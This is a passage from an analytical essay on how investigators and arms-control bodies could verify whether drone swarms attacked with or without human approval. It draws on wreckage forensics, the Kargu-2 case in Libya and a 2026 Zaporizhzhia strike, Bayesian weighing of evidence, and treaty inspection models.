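Unregistered weapons are the most serious gap. A drone that a state never declared has no glass box, no entry in the hash tree and no place in the sample, so the state could follow the rules with its registered swarms and use undeclared ones for autonomous attacks. Inspectors can compare the register with factory output and stocks, but small drones are easy to build and hide. Drones lost in an attack may provide better evidence. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that armies that use drones in large numbers also lose them in large numbers. If investigators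 recover a drone whose serial number isn't in the register, they know that the sealed records are incomplete.

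## Reading autonomy from observed attacks and recovered drones

A drone that nobody registered has no sealed record, but defenders can film it as it attacks and take it apart if it crashes. Kallenborn argues that arms control for autonomous weapons should focus on this kind of evidence. Traditional inspections cover production and acquisition, which makes sense for nuclear weapons because they require special materials and equipment. But a simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Kallenborn therefore wants investigators to determine, during or after a battle, whether a state used a forbidden weapon, so that other states could impose sanctions. He doesn't expect this to stop all use, but he thinks it could deter the worst cases.

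Investigators can study observed attacks and recovered drones without the attacker's help, a major advantage over operator tests, declarations and sealed records. But they cannot see the operator, so they have to infer from the drone's movements and parts whether a person chose the target.

### Signs in the air

Software can react faster than any person, and Kallenborn thinks good sensors might record the difference. Suppose a camera at the edge of the valley films the 35th vehicle as it comes out from behind the farmhouse, and a drone turns towards it 0.4 seconds later. A remote operator would have needed at least 1.4 seconds to order the turn: say 0.2 seconds for the picture to reach the console, a second to notice the vehicle and decide, and another 0.2 seconds for the order to reach the drone. A computer must therefore have turned the drone.

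The computer may still have been carrying out a person's decision. Another drone could have shown the operator the vehicle while it was behind the farmhouse, and the operator could have approved it as a target then. Some fast movements are also unrelated to targets. Russia has given its Shahed attack drones rear cameras for detecting and avoiding interceptors, according to tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. A sudden swerve away from an interceptor is not evidence of who chose the drone's destination.

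A fast reaction can suggest that a computer was in charge. A slow reaction is even weaker evidence and can't confirm that a person was in charge, because a programmer can make the software wait three seconds before every attack.

The number of drones is easier to observe. Kallenborn considers it unlikely that individual operators control each drone when hundreds attack together. But in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's mass attack on Russian air bases, each drone reportedly had its own pilot (Lieber Institute, *Whose Decision Was It?*, 2026). Russia launches Shaheds in waves of several hundred without hundreds of pilots, because people program most of the routes in advance. Kallenborn acknowledges that pre-programmed satellite navigation, which has caused arms controllers little concern, can look much like coordination. If observers know that few pilots were available, a large number of drones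 may rule out steering by hand, but a person may still have chosen every target before launch.

Adaptation is better evidence of autonomy, since a drone on a fixed route can't respond to something its planners didn't foresee. Drones in the valley might, for example, go around a newly arrived gun or divide up the targets of drones that the defenders have shot down. They could still do both while attacking only targets that the operator approved before launch.

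An attack on something nobody could have put on the list would be more revealing. Suppose the 35th vehicle enters the valley ten minutes after launch, the defenders have been jamming every radio link since before it arrived, and a drone hits it. The operator can't have approved that particular vehicle. This refutes a claim that the operator approved each target, but not a claim that they approved a type of target within a set area and period. The defenders would also have to show that their jamming had cut every link, which is difficult. Some drones receive their orders through a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them, and radio jamming doesn't affect it.

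The argument about numbers also applies to independent sub-groups. Suppose the 40 drones split into eight groups of five, and each group reacts to a different event within the same ten seconds. One person couldn't direct all eight groups, so either software directs them or at least eight operators do. A force that already needs seven operators to judge its targets could plausibly have eight. But if the same brigade carried out three such attacks at once, it would need 24 operators to direct every group. Observers who knew that it had only 14 trained operators could conclude that software was directing some of the groups.

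Even then, the software may only have been moving the drones between targets that people had approved. The groups might also have been following separate timed plans, some steps of which happened to coincide with events on the ground. Repeated observations would make coincidence less likely. But to measure any of these signs accurately, defenders need synchronized recordings of the drones, the targets and the radio traffic, and making them may not be a priority during an attack.

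### What examiners can recover

A downed drone may contain antennas and receivers, a flight controller, a processor for image recognition, and storage chips, which can hold flight logs, altitude data, pictures, video and software. An inspector looking for evidence of human control would learn the most from the settings that determine whether the drone waits for approval, the list of things it may attack, and a log of messages it received.

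Examiners have more experience with civilian drones. In 2017 Devon Clark and colleagues at the University of New Haven published a forensic study of the DJI Phantom III, a popular camera drone. They decoded logs of its positions, battery levels and flight times from its internal storage. They could link a user to a particular drone by comparing these logs with files on the phone that controlled it. They also found that switching the drone on creates a new log and may delete old data if the storage is full, so a soldier who switches on a recovered drone could destroy evidence.

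Matching a drone to its controller would help an inspector a lot, but in war the controller usually stays with the other side. Military drones are also harder to examine than commercial ones. Kallenborn notes that for many commercial models, examiners have reference copies of the software and know which components to expect. They have nothing similar for a new weapon.

Ukrainian examiners have nevertheless learned a fair amount from Russian drones. Ukraine's military intelligence took apart a V2U, the attack drone whose coloured wings mark its place in the queue. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that it found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer suited to image recognition, on a board from the Chinese firm Leetop. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* also lists an Intel wireless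 adapter, a Sony light sensor and a Swiss microcontroller. The drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, so it depends less on satellite signals, which Ukraine can jam.

The same family of computer has turned up in at least three other Russian weapons, including a cruise missile and an upgraded Shahed called the MS001. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* bases its description of the MS001 on a Ukrainian general's LinkedIn post. An inspector could follow up the post as a lead, but it is much weaker evidence than a laboratory report.

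A Shahed-136 that Ukraine shot down contained a Jetson Orin computer and a radio modem. According to United24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*, the modem lets operators control the drone manually from up to 150 kilometres away. The list of parts doesn't show whether the drone finds its own target, helps a pilot recognise one, or can do either depending on its settings.

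### Encryption, damage and doubtful custody

Investigators often can't read the settings that would answer this question. *Cyber threat in drone systems* (Mohammed, Omolara and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 obstacles to investigating drones. Some data sit in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power fails, as it usually does in a crash. Encryption can make the rest useless without the key. Somebody may have wiped the logs, falsified the times or inserted false location data. There are also no common standards for what a drone should log or how investigators should handle it.

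One proposal is key escrow, in which a trusted third party holds the keys and releases them for a lawful investigation. This could work for delivery drones, but armed forces would be much less willing to adopt it, because the enemy usually finds the wreck first and a leaked key would expose every drone that used it.

Many military drones can also destroy their own data, and a drone that attacks by exploding destroys most of its data even without a special mechanism. Examiners therefore learn mainly from drones that failed because defenders shot them down, they hit something on the way or their warheads didn't explode. These drones can show what their type can do, but they may have behaved differently from the ones that reached their targets.

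The side that recovers a drone could alter its files, and often has a motive to accuse the side that launched it. To limit this risk, examiners can photograph the drone where it fell, open it in front of a neutral observer, and copy the storage through a device that blocks writing to it. They can publish a hash of the copy the same day. If the launching state has deposited a sealed record for that serial number, examiners can compare the copy with that record. These steps protect the files after the examination begins, but can't show that nobody altered them in the hours before.

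### A missing receiver and a missing AI chip

If a drone seems unable to receive remote input, Kallenborn regards this as strong evidence that it operated autonomously. He regards the lack of a chip designed for AI as strong evidence that a drone has no autonomous capabilities.

The first conclusion holds if "operated autonomously" means that nobody steered the drone in flight. But a person may have chosen its target before launch, as with a cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates, in which case it wasn't an autonomous weapon. Examiners also have to be sure the receiver was missing from the start. An antenna can break off or burn, and a drone that is controlled through a cable doesn't need one.

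The memory can help distinguish these cases.

| | Memory holds the coordinates or picture of one target | Memory holds a list of object types |
|---|---|---|
| No receiver | A person may have chosen the target before launch | Software chose the object, within any limits that people had set |
| Working receiver | A person may have chosen the target before launch or in flight | A person or software may have chosen it; a log of received messages might show which |

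Even the coordinates of a single target leave some doubt, because a planning program on the ground could have chosen them without anyone checking.

The second conclusion is weaker, because simple recognition software can run on an ordinary processor and some autonomous weapons use no recognition software at all. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours, searches for signals from air-defence radars and dives at any radar it finds. Its manufacturer calls it an autonomous weapon, according to an article from *The Verge* that Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. An inspector who looked only for an AI chip could easily have concluded that the Harpy was not autonomous.

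Both conclusions become less reliable with swarms. If drone 3 leads the group and chooses all the targets, drone 17 needs only a cheap processor and a radio. An examiner who recovered drone 17 would find a working receiver and no AI chip, which would seem to point to human control even though a computer on drone 3 had chosen every target. The missing chip is evidence about only one drone, and the swarm's decisions may be made on another drone or on a computer on the ground. Examiners should try to recover several drones, including the leader if there is one.

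### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people rests largely on two sentences. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive near Tripoli that began a year earlier, in which forces of the UN-recognised government drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The experts wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down convoys and retreating fighters and attacked them remotely. In the next sentence they wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, which they called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

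The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. KPBS (2021) reports that it can operate manually or autonomously.

The "or" in this wording leaves open the possibility that remotely piloted aircraft carried out some or all of the attacks. In the sentence about programming, the experts described what the weapons could do without a link, but didn't say that the link was off in any attack. "Find" suggests that the weapon searches for its target, but the experts didn't explain what it searched for or who had set the limits.

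The report also doesn't say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The report's next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but on a close reading this refers to the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's forces, though *The Verge* took it to mean the forces themselves.

The evidence behind the two sentences is hard to assess. The annex on the Kargu-2 is a one-page infographic, and the sentence on autonomy has no citation of its own. The experts say they identified the weapon in Libya on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began.

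The investigators were far more thorough in showing that the cargo ship Bana had delivered weapons to Tripoli. They documented a gap of two days, 14 hours and 33 minutes in its tracking signal, and had access to testimony from three crew members, photographs of the weapons on board and a receipt for fuel delivered in the port. But they were investigating breaches of an arms embargo, and the presence of a Kargu-2 in Libya was a breach regardless of how it chose its targets, so they had little reason to establish whether a person had approved each attack.

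Kallenborn told *The Verge* that the report "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the fighting had involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

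Some later accounts left out this ambiguity. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* said the report described Kargu-2 drones striking a retreating column, but the report doesn't establish which weapon hit which target.

Ismail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence industry agency, later denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could have the technology. STM denied that its drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet the company had advertised on-board machine learning that could respond to targets such as vehicles and people, though this may have meant following a target that an operator had already chosen. STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities before the report came out and to play them down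 afterwards.

Better evidence might have settled the matter. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reports that remnants of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya. Investigators would have needed to link the wreck to a particular attack by its position, date and serial number. They would also have needed readable memory showing whether the drone was in manual or autonomous mode, whether it held one target or a list of target types, and when it last received a message. A recording of radio traffic from the hour of the attack could have confirmed what the memory showed. The UN experts mention that Turkey operated signals intelligence in the area, so a recording may exist, but Turkey would hold it. The crew's testimony would also have helped.

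### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

Investigators had much better evidence for a Russian attack six years later. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station, and software on board then chose the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

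Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* gives the most detailed account of the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, and Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from any of them. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules in wreckage from the attack and in intact test drones. The modules were not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code listing the types of object the drone was trained to attack.

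Ukrainian commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had Nvidia modules and no antennas, and later examinations confirmed it, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The list of object types is arguably better evidence, because the Shahed with the radio modem had the same kind of module even though people could steer it.

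The case also shows how one finding can help rule out other explanations for another. Missing antennas might have broken off, but that wouldn't explain the radio silence. A drone with no link might have been flying to fixed coordinates, but then it would have had little need for a list of things to attack.

These findings are open to some doubt, partly because most came from officials in Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but this doesn't establish how the drone used them. The public accounts don't make clear which data investigators read from the drone that exploded and which they read from the test drones, and the test drones may have carried a different version of the software. The drone also hit a wall before it reached its target, so the claim that it was aiming for the propane tanks is an inference from the code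 and the direction of flight. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) retell the same New York Times investigation, so an inspector should count all these reports as one source.

"Fully autonomous" is also slightly misleading, since people chose the petrol station. Russia could argue that the operators chose the target and the software only picked the point of impact. To test this, examiners would want to know whether the drone would have attacked a propane tank it saw two kilometres short of the station. If the software limited attacks to the station, the operators had approved a type of target in a small area. If the drone would have attacked the first tank it recognised, the operators had chosen little more than the direction of flight.

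It is also unclear whether the six drones were a swarm. Without radio, they could still have coordinated by sight, as the V2U does, but nobody has reported evidence that they shared information or divided up targets. They may simply have flown the same route.

There is far less evidence for the best-known claim about an autonomous swarm, the developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of ten Ukrainian drones that attacked on their own. The attack took place near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). In this account, the drones cut their own communications link in what people called "Terminator mode". In an earlier report, they lost contact with their operators. The difference matters for human control because somebody intended the drones to attack alone in the first version, while in the second it may have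 been an accident.

Kyiv has not confirmed the Chasiv Yar attack, and no wreck, log or recording from it has become public. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, in a passage that cites Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister. This could corroborate the attack, but the report may refer to other attacks or originate with the same developer.

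### Intercepts, manuals and witnesses

Intercepted communications could supply some of the evidence missing from Chasiv Yar. An intercepted order to switch to autonomous mode would reveal more about human control than any wreckage. Even encrypted traffic can be useful, because its timing is visible. If a console sends a short message two seconds before each of 30 dives, the messages may well be approvals, although a program could be sending them. If the console sends nothing during the whole attack, the operator approved the targets earlier or not at all.

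Governments often keep intercepts secret to protect their methods, and a finding that nobody else can check persuades few people. The UN experts on Libya, however, were able to share recordings on request of Russian cargo flight crews talking to air traffic control in Cyprus. The recordings showed that aircraft which had declared one Libyan airfield as their destination later reported leaving from another. The experts could share them partly because crews and controllers talk on open frequencies, which a drone unit would avoid.

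Doctrine can make a claim of autonomous use more or less plausible. Kallenborn points out that an armed force has to fit any autonomous weapon into its organisation, training and personnel. A captured manual would support the claim if, for example, it taught crews to load a list of object types and launch, but not how to approve targets.

Official policy is a poorer guide to autonomy. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits using AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Yet tportal reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence ministry, says both sides already have drones that steer themselves towards a target in the last part of the flight. Fedorov has said that Ukraine recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. The prohibition may be narrower than Small Wars Journal's summary suggests,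 or Ukraine may no longer follow it in practice.

Witnesses on the ground can describe what a drone did, but they may mistake their interpretation for an observation. A Russian military blogger, quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, wrote that Ukraine's Hornet drones fly along roads at a height of about 200 metres, identify a target and attack, usually too quietly for anyone to react. He could know how high and how quietly they flew, but he couldn't see whether software or a pilot watching the video had identified the target.

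Ukrainian accounts of the Hornet are also inconsistent. The Azov corps credits its "strike UAV pilots" with the attacks. Experts quoted in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) say that Ukraine can launch hundreds of the drones towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. These accounts may both be right if crews can choose between piloting the drone and letting AI direct it, or if "pilot" has come to mean the person who launches it.

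Operators would be the most useful witnesses because they could explain what appeared on their screens, whether the drones waited for them and whether they could refuse a target. But investigators may have access only to captured operators, who have reason to say what their captors want to hear. An operator facing a war crimes charge may also prefer to blame the software, and a commander facing one may prefer to blame the operator. Investigators should interview crew members separately and ask for details they can check against a captured console, such as the wording of a menu or the number of clicks needed to approve an attack.

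## Deciding whether a state has complied

The evidence about one attack may include a drone without a receiver, a sealed record that shows an approval, and a captured operator who blames the software. Someone has to decide from this evidence whether the state complied, and how sure to be before accusing its government. The decision may come too late to affect the war.

### In time for what?

Paul Nitze's standard for effective verification, which Mittelsteadt quotes, requires a state to discover any "militarily significant" violation early enough to deny the violator its benefit. It tolerates small violations. Nitze had nuclear weapons in mind, which a state can't build quickly in large numbers.

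A swarm violation can be legally serious but militarily minor. If the 40 drones in the valley chose their own targets once, the state would have broken its promise without changing the course of the war. But if it let 4,000 drones choose their own targets on the war's first night, the other side might have no air defences left by morning. With four technicians for every 40 drones, the state could make that switch in less than an hour.

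Altmann proposes checking attacks months afterwards. Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, and an audit the following winter would have come too late to deny either side the benefit of a violation. In Russia's war against Ukraine, now in its fifth year, a finding six months after an attack could still lead to sanctions, or to better air defences for the victim. Late checks can therefore meet Nitze's standard only if the war outlasts both the investigation and the response.

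Fast conversion also helps the victim of a violation a little, because it loses less by finding out late. A government that discovers a secret missile force may need years to match it, but one that learns its enemy has switched its drones to autonomous mode can switch its own within the hour. This works only if it has kept an autonomous mode in reserve. If every party does so, the treaty restricts how armies operate their drones but leaves them able to switch to autonomous operation at short notice.

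Deterrence and accountability don't require early warning. Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and money can get round any check, but thinks a check can still discourage cheating if the state can't be sure it will escape discovery. Suppose the harm from exposure would be four times a government's gain from cheating. A chance of discovery above 25 per cent should then deter it, even if discovery comes a year later. The prospect of later discovery probably won't deter a government that expects to lose the war next week.

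Accountability means establishing who broke the rule so that courts, other governments or victims can act. This can be worth doing even if it takes years.

Weak verification can also lead states to cheat when they would otherwise comply. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) argues that states have a reason to cheat first if they expect others to cheat undetected. An audit that catches most violations may still fail to deter cheating if the parties don't believe it works.

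### Adding up the evidence

No single video or piece of wreckage is likely to settle whether software chose the targets, so investigators have to combine several weak signs. They can use Bayes' rule, starting with the odds that an attack was autonomous and multiplying them by how many times more likely each sign is in an autonomous attack than in a human-controlled one.

Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20 per cent. Observers then report that the drones turned towards their targets faster than a remote operator could have ordered, which is three times likelier under autonomy. They also detected no radio traffic, which is five times likelier. If the two signs are independent, the new odds are:

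1/4 × 3 × 5 = 15/4

Odds of 15 to 4 are a probability of 15/19, or about 79 per cent. All these figures are illustrative. Nobody has published measurements of how often such signs appear in either kind of attack, but a treaty body could start collecting them by filming test flights in both modes.

An example with 1,000 imagined attacks, 200 of them autonomous, helps show what independence means. Fast turns occur in 60 per cent of the autonomous attacks and 20 per cent of the others. Radio silence occurs in 50 per cent of the autonomous attacks and 10 per cent of the others.

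| What investigators know | Autonomous attacks that fit | Human-controlled attacks that fit | Probability of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Fast turns | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Fast turns and radio silence, independent | 60 | 16 | 79% |
| Fast turns and radio silence, partly from one cause | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Fast turns and radio silence, always together under human control | 60 | 80 | 43% |

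The last row could occur in practice, because drones can turn quickly and need no radio if an operator approves fixed targets before launch. If all 80 silent attacks under human control are of this kind, all 80 also show fast turns. The radio silence then adds no further evidence, and an investigator who multiplied by five anyway would report 79 per cent instead of the correct 43.

Counting several news reports of one investigation as separate signs, as could easily happen with the Zaporizhzhia attack, creates the same error.

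Evidence in the state's favour goes into the same calculation. Suppose the state opens a sealed record in which an operator approved these specific targets before launch. If such a record is ten times less likely to exist after an autonomous attack than after one under human control, the probability that the attack was autonomous falls from 79 per cent to about 27 per cent.

Governments that agree on every sign can still disagree about whether a state has complied, because they start with different expectations. Given the two independent signs, an ally that starts with a 1 per cent probability of a violation would raise it to 13 per cent, while an enemy that starts at 50 per cent would raise it to 94 per cent. A treaty body should therefore publish how strongly it weighs each sign, so that others can apply those weights to their own starting probabilities.

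Verifiers also have to compare the result with what the state claimed. A 79 per cent probability that software picked the targets is not evidence of a breach if the state claimed only that a person had approved the type of target, the area and the time period.

### Two ways to be wrong

Inspectors and governments can miss a violation or see one that doesn't exist, and they have made both mistakes about Iraq. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over chemical and biological weapons that Iraq no longer had.

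A false accusation could bring sanctions on a state whose operators approved every target for its swarms. It could also give that state's enemy an excuse to drop its own restraint. A missed violation lets a state benefit from cheating and leaves the people its drones threaten without protection.

If a false accusation does harm *F* and a missed violation does harm *M*, accusing the state is the less harmful choice on average once the probability of a violation exceeds:

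F / (F + M)

If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 75 per cent, so the 79 per cent from the independent signs would justify an accusation but the 60 per cent from the partly linked ones would not. Nobody can measure *F* and *M* in a real war, but the formula shows why different steps need different thresholds. Asking a state for its sealed record does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If that harm is a ninth of *M*, the threshold is 10 per cent, and the treaty body could ask for the record before seeing any signs.

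A public finding needs much more evidence. Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria named a party as responsible when they had "reasonable grounds to believe" it was, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. A similar standard would suit swarms, provided the treaty body says which standard it has used.

Screening many attacks produces more false alarms. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks, of which ten are autonomous. A computer that looks for suspicious signs flags nine of the ten, but also flags 4 per cent of the other 990, or about 40. More than four fifths of the flagged attacks are therefore not autonomous, so a flag should lead only to a request for records.

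A state may refuse the request to protect military secrets even if it has complied, but states that have violated the treaty presumably refuse more often. If they refuse four times as often, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 20 to 50 per cent, which is not proof. A treaty could avoid this problem by making the failure to produce a record a breach in itself. The treaty body could then report a proven breach of the duty to keep records and call the attack "undetermined". The treaty would need an exception for records lost when the enemy destroys a console, so that states are not punished for battle losses.

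### Who could judge

Altmann's preferred model is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has its own inspectors and laboratories. Its work in Syria shows what such a body can do in a war. From 2014 its Fact-Finding Mission examined more than 70 reported chemical attacks and concluded that chemical weapons had been used, or probably used, in about 20. At first it had no mandate to identify the perpetrators. In June 2018 member states voted to give the organisation that power, over the objections of Russia, Syria and others.

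Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons first reached Douma two weeks after the chemical attack there in April 2018, and the organisation did not attribute the attack to the Syrian air force until January 2023. Two weeks is more than enough time to remove the wreck of a small drone. Sealed records would help because inspectors can request them from their own offices, although this works only if the state answers.

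States can also inspect one another. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could visit the other's declared bases up to 18 times a year. The inspectors understood the weapons because their own country had similar missiles. Under a treaty on swarms, Russian and Ukrainian officers would examine each other's consoles, and each side could dismiss the other's findings as propaganda. A small country with no swarms would have no qualified inspectors to send. Mutual inspection also stops when relations break down. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

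Independent monitors can start without anyone's permission. Since 1999 the Landmine Monitor, which campaigners against landmines set up, has published yearly reports on mine use based on local researchers, official statements and the press. In 2013, after journalists and campaigners reported new minefields north of Sana'a, Yemen admitted a 2011 violation of the landmine treaty. Similar monitors could collect footage and wreckage of drones, including drones belonging to states outside a treaty. But they have no right to see a console or a sealed record, and it is much harder to show from a drone that no human approved an attack than to show from a mine in the ground that someone used a banned weapon.

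The three models could be combined. Monitors would report suspicious attacks, a treaty body would open the records and publish a finding, and governments would decide how to respond. It seems wise to keep the finding separate from the response, because governments that vote on the facts tend to favor their allies.

### Inspections on request

Several treaties let states demand an inspection when they suspect cheating, and they have hardly ever done so.

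| Procedure | How it starts | What inspectors may do | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | One member asks. It goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours | Enter any site, declared or not, within 108 hours of reaching the country, and stay for up to 84 hours | None since the treaty took effect in 1997 |
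| Fact-finding mission under the landmine treaty | Members decide, by majority vote if necessary | Send up to nine experts for up to 14 days, with 72 hours' notice | None in the treaty's first 25 years |
| Special inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency | The agency asks the state | Visit places outside routine inspections | Two cases in the agency's first 60 years: Romania, which invited it in 1992, and North Korea, which refused in 1993 |
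| Routine inspection under New START | Each side picks a declared base | Check missiles, bombers and warhead numbers | 328 before the pandemic stopped them in 2020 |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. But a government that requests one makes a public accusation, may have to reveal its intelligence, and may face a request in return. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspected state can claim they cleared it.

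Baker notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency investigates suspect sites much more often under its newer, stronger agreements, which make investigations far easier politically. A treaty on swarms could let each member request records perhaps five times a year without giving reasons, which would make requests routine. If the treaty body sent these requests in the same form as its random checks, the state receiving one wouldn't know whether another member had asked for it.

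Physical challenge inspections are less suited to swarms than to chemical weapons. The chemical weapons rules let a state protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off its computers. These measures barely hinder a search for nerve gas, but someone inspecting a swarm would learn almost nothing with the computers logged off.

### Impossible, or unnecessary?

Altmann reports that in 2021 the United States' National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged arms control of AI-enabled weapons to be "currently technically unverifiable". He agrees about inspections before an attack, but thinks checks afterwards can give an "adequate degree of certainty". The commission also wanted the government to pursue technical means of verification. Its judgement was about AI weapons in general, a much harder subject than whether a person approved a particular strike.

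Altmann is still more confident than the evidence justifies, because nobody seems to have built the recorders his scheme requires. States could start with joint trials. Britain and Norway, for example, rehearsed verifying warhead dismantlement together, although Norway has no nuclear weapons.

Another version of the objection is that AI offers inspectors no measurement that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue this in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrasting AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The objection is partly right for swarms, because inspectors can measure the time and position of a strike and the length of a radio silence,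 but not an operator's judgement.

Altmann also warns that some governments have used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting arms control they disliked. After the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999, partly over verification, the government commissioned scientific studies, which appeared in 2002 and 2012. The treaty's network of about 300 sensor stations is one of the strong verification systems in which Baker found no known major failures, though his review would not include a violation that everybody missed. The United States still hasn't ratified the treaty, so better technology clearly didn't decide the Senate's position.

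A more practical worry is that states will find the checks too intrusive. Türkiye has objected to sharing source code, according to a United Nations transcript, and checks that use hashes and months-old videos would at least avoid that. States have also accepted more intrusion than they first said they would. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they allowed them for the more sensitive long-range ones. Baker concedes that states will probably give up less to verify AI than they did to verify nuclear weapons, because they consider it less urgent.

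Inspections before use don't work because a permitted drone is easy to convert into an autonomous one. The only complete solution would have been to ban all armed drones. Inspectors could have checked compliance with such a ban by looking for bomb bays and mountings under the wings, but Altmann thinks it is too late because around 40 countries already own armed drones. Auditing attacks has the advantage that it doesn't matter when the crew changed the software. A careful army would also want to practise with an autonomous mode before trusting it in battle, and others could notice the practice.

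States outside the treaty are harder to deal with. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons systems defy rigid attempts at arms control* expects the major military powers to stay out and recommends shared norms and agreements between rivals instead. It points out that China, India, Russia and the United States never joined the landmine treaty. Members can also come under pressure to leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since done because of the threat from Russia.

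Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, reply with the example of cluster munitions. In 2007 a group of states stopped waiting for consensus in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and agreed on a goal of their own, with a two-year deadline, voting and a role for campaigners. By the paper's count, 111 states have joined the resulting treaty, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons. Wan, Tefera and colleagues believe that using cluster munitions now damages a state's reputation. That may be so, but people can see a cluster bomb on the ground, and an autonomous attack can't damage a state's reputation if nobody recognises that it was autonomous.

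A ban may not need verification. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight. In the strongest form, an independent body checks what states do. In weaker forms, states report on themselves or only consult one another when somebody has a concern. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight, though that figure depends on some quick sorting at a two-day research workshop.

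States often sign agreements that have no oversight, but signing does not show that they keep them. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people has no inspectors and has held up well, probably because armies had little use for the weapon and the injuries would be obvious. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for years after joining it. Autonomous swarms are useful and their use is easy to deny, so the biological weapons ban looks like the closer comparison.

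Wan and colleagues also found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that verification depends on political conditions, above all on some trust between rivals who both feel vulnerable. On that view, a better recorder alone would not persuade states to accept inspectors in a treaty on swarms.

### What governments have said since 2025

The talks have dealt very little with verification. In *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, Acheson (2025) describes delegates and campaigners at the UN consultations of May 2025 suggesting rules on victim assistance, environmental repair and biased algorithms, but she mentions no proposal for inspections. Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States objected mainly to a second forum beside the one in Geneva.

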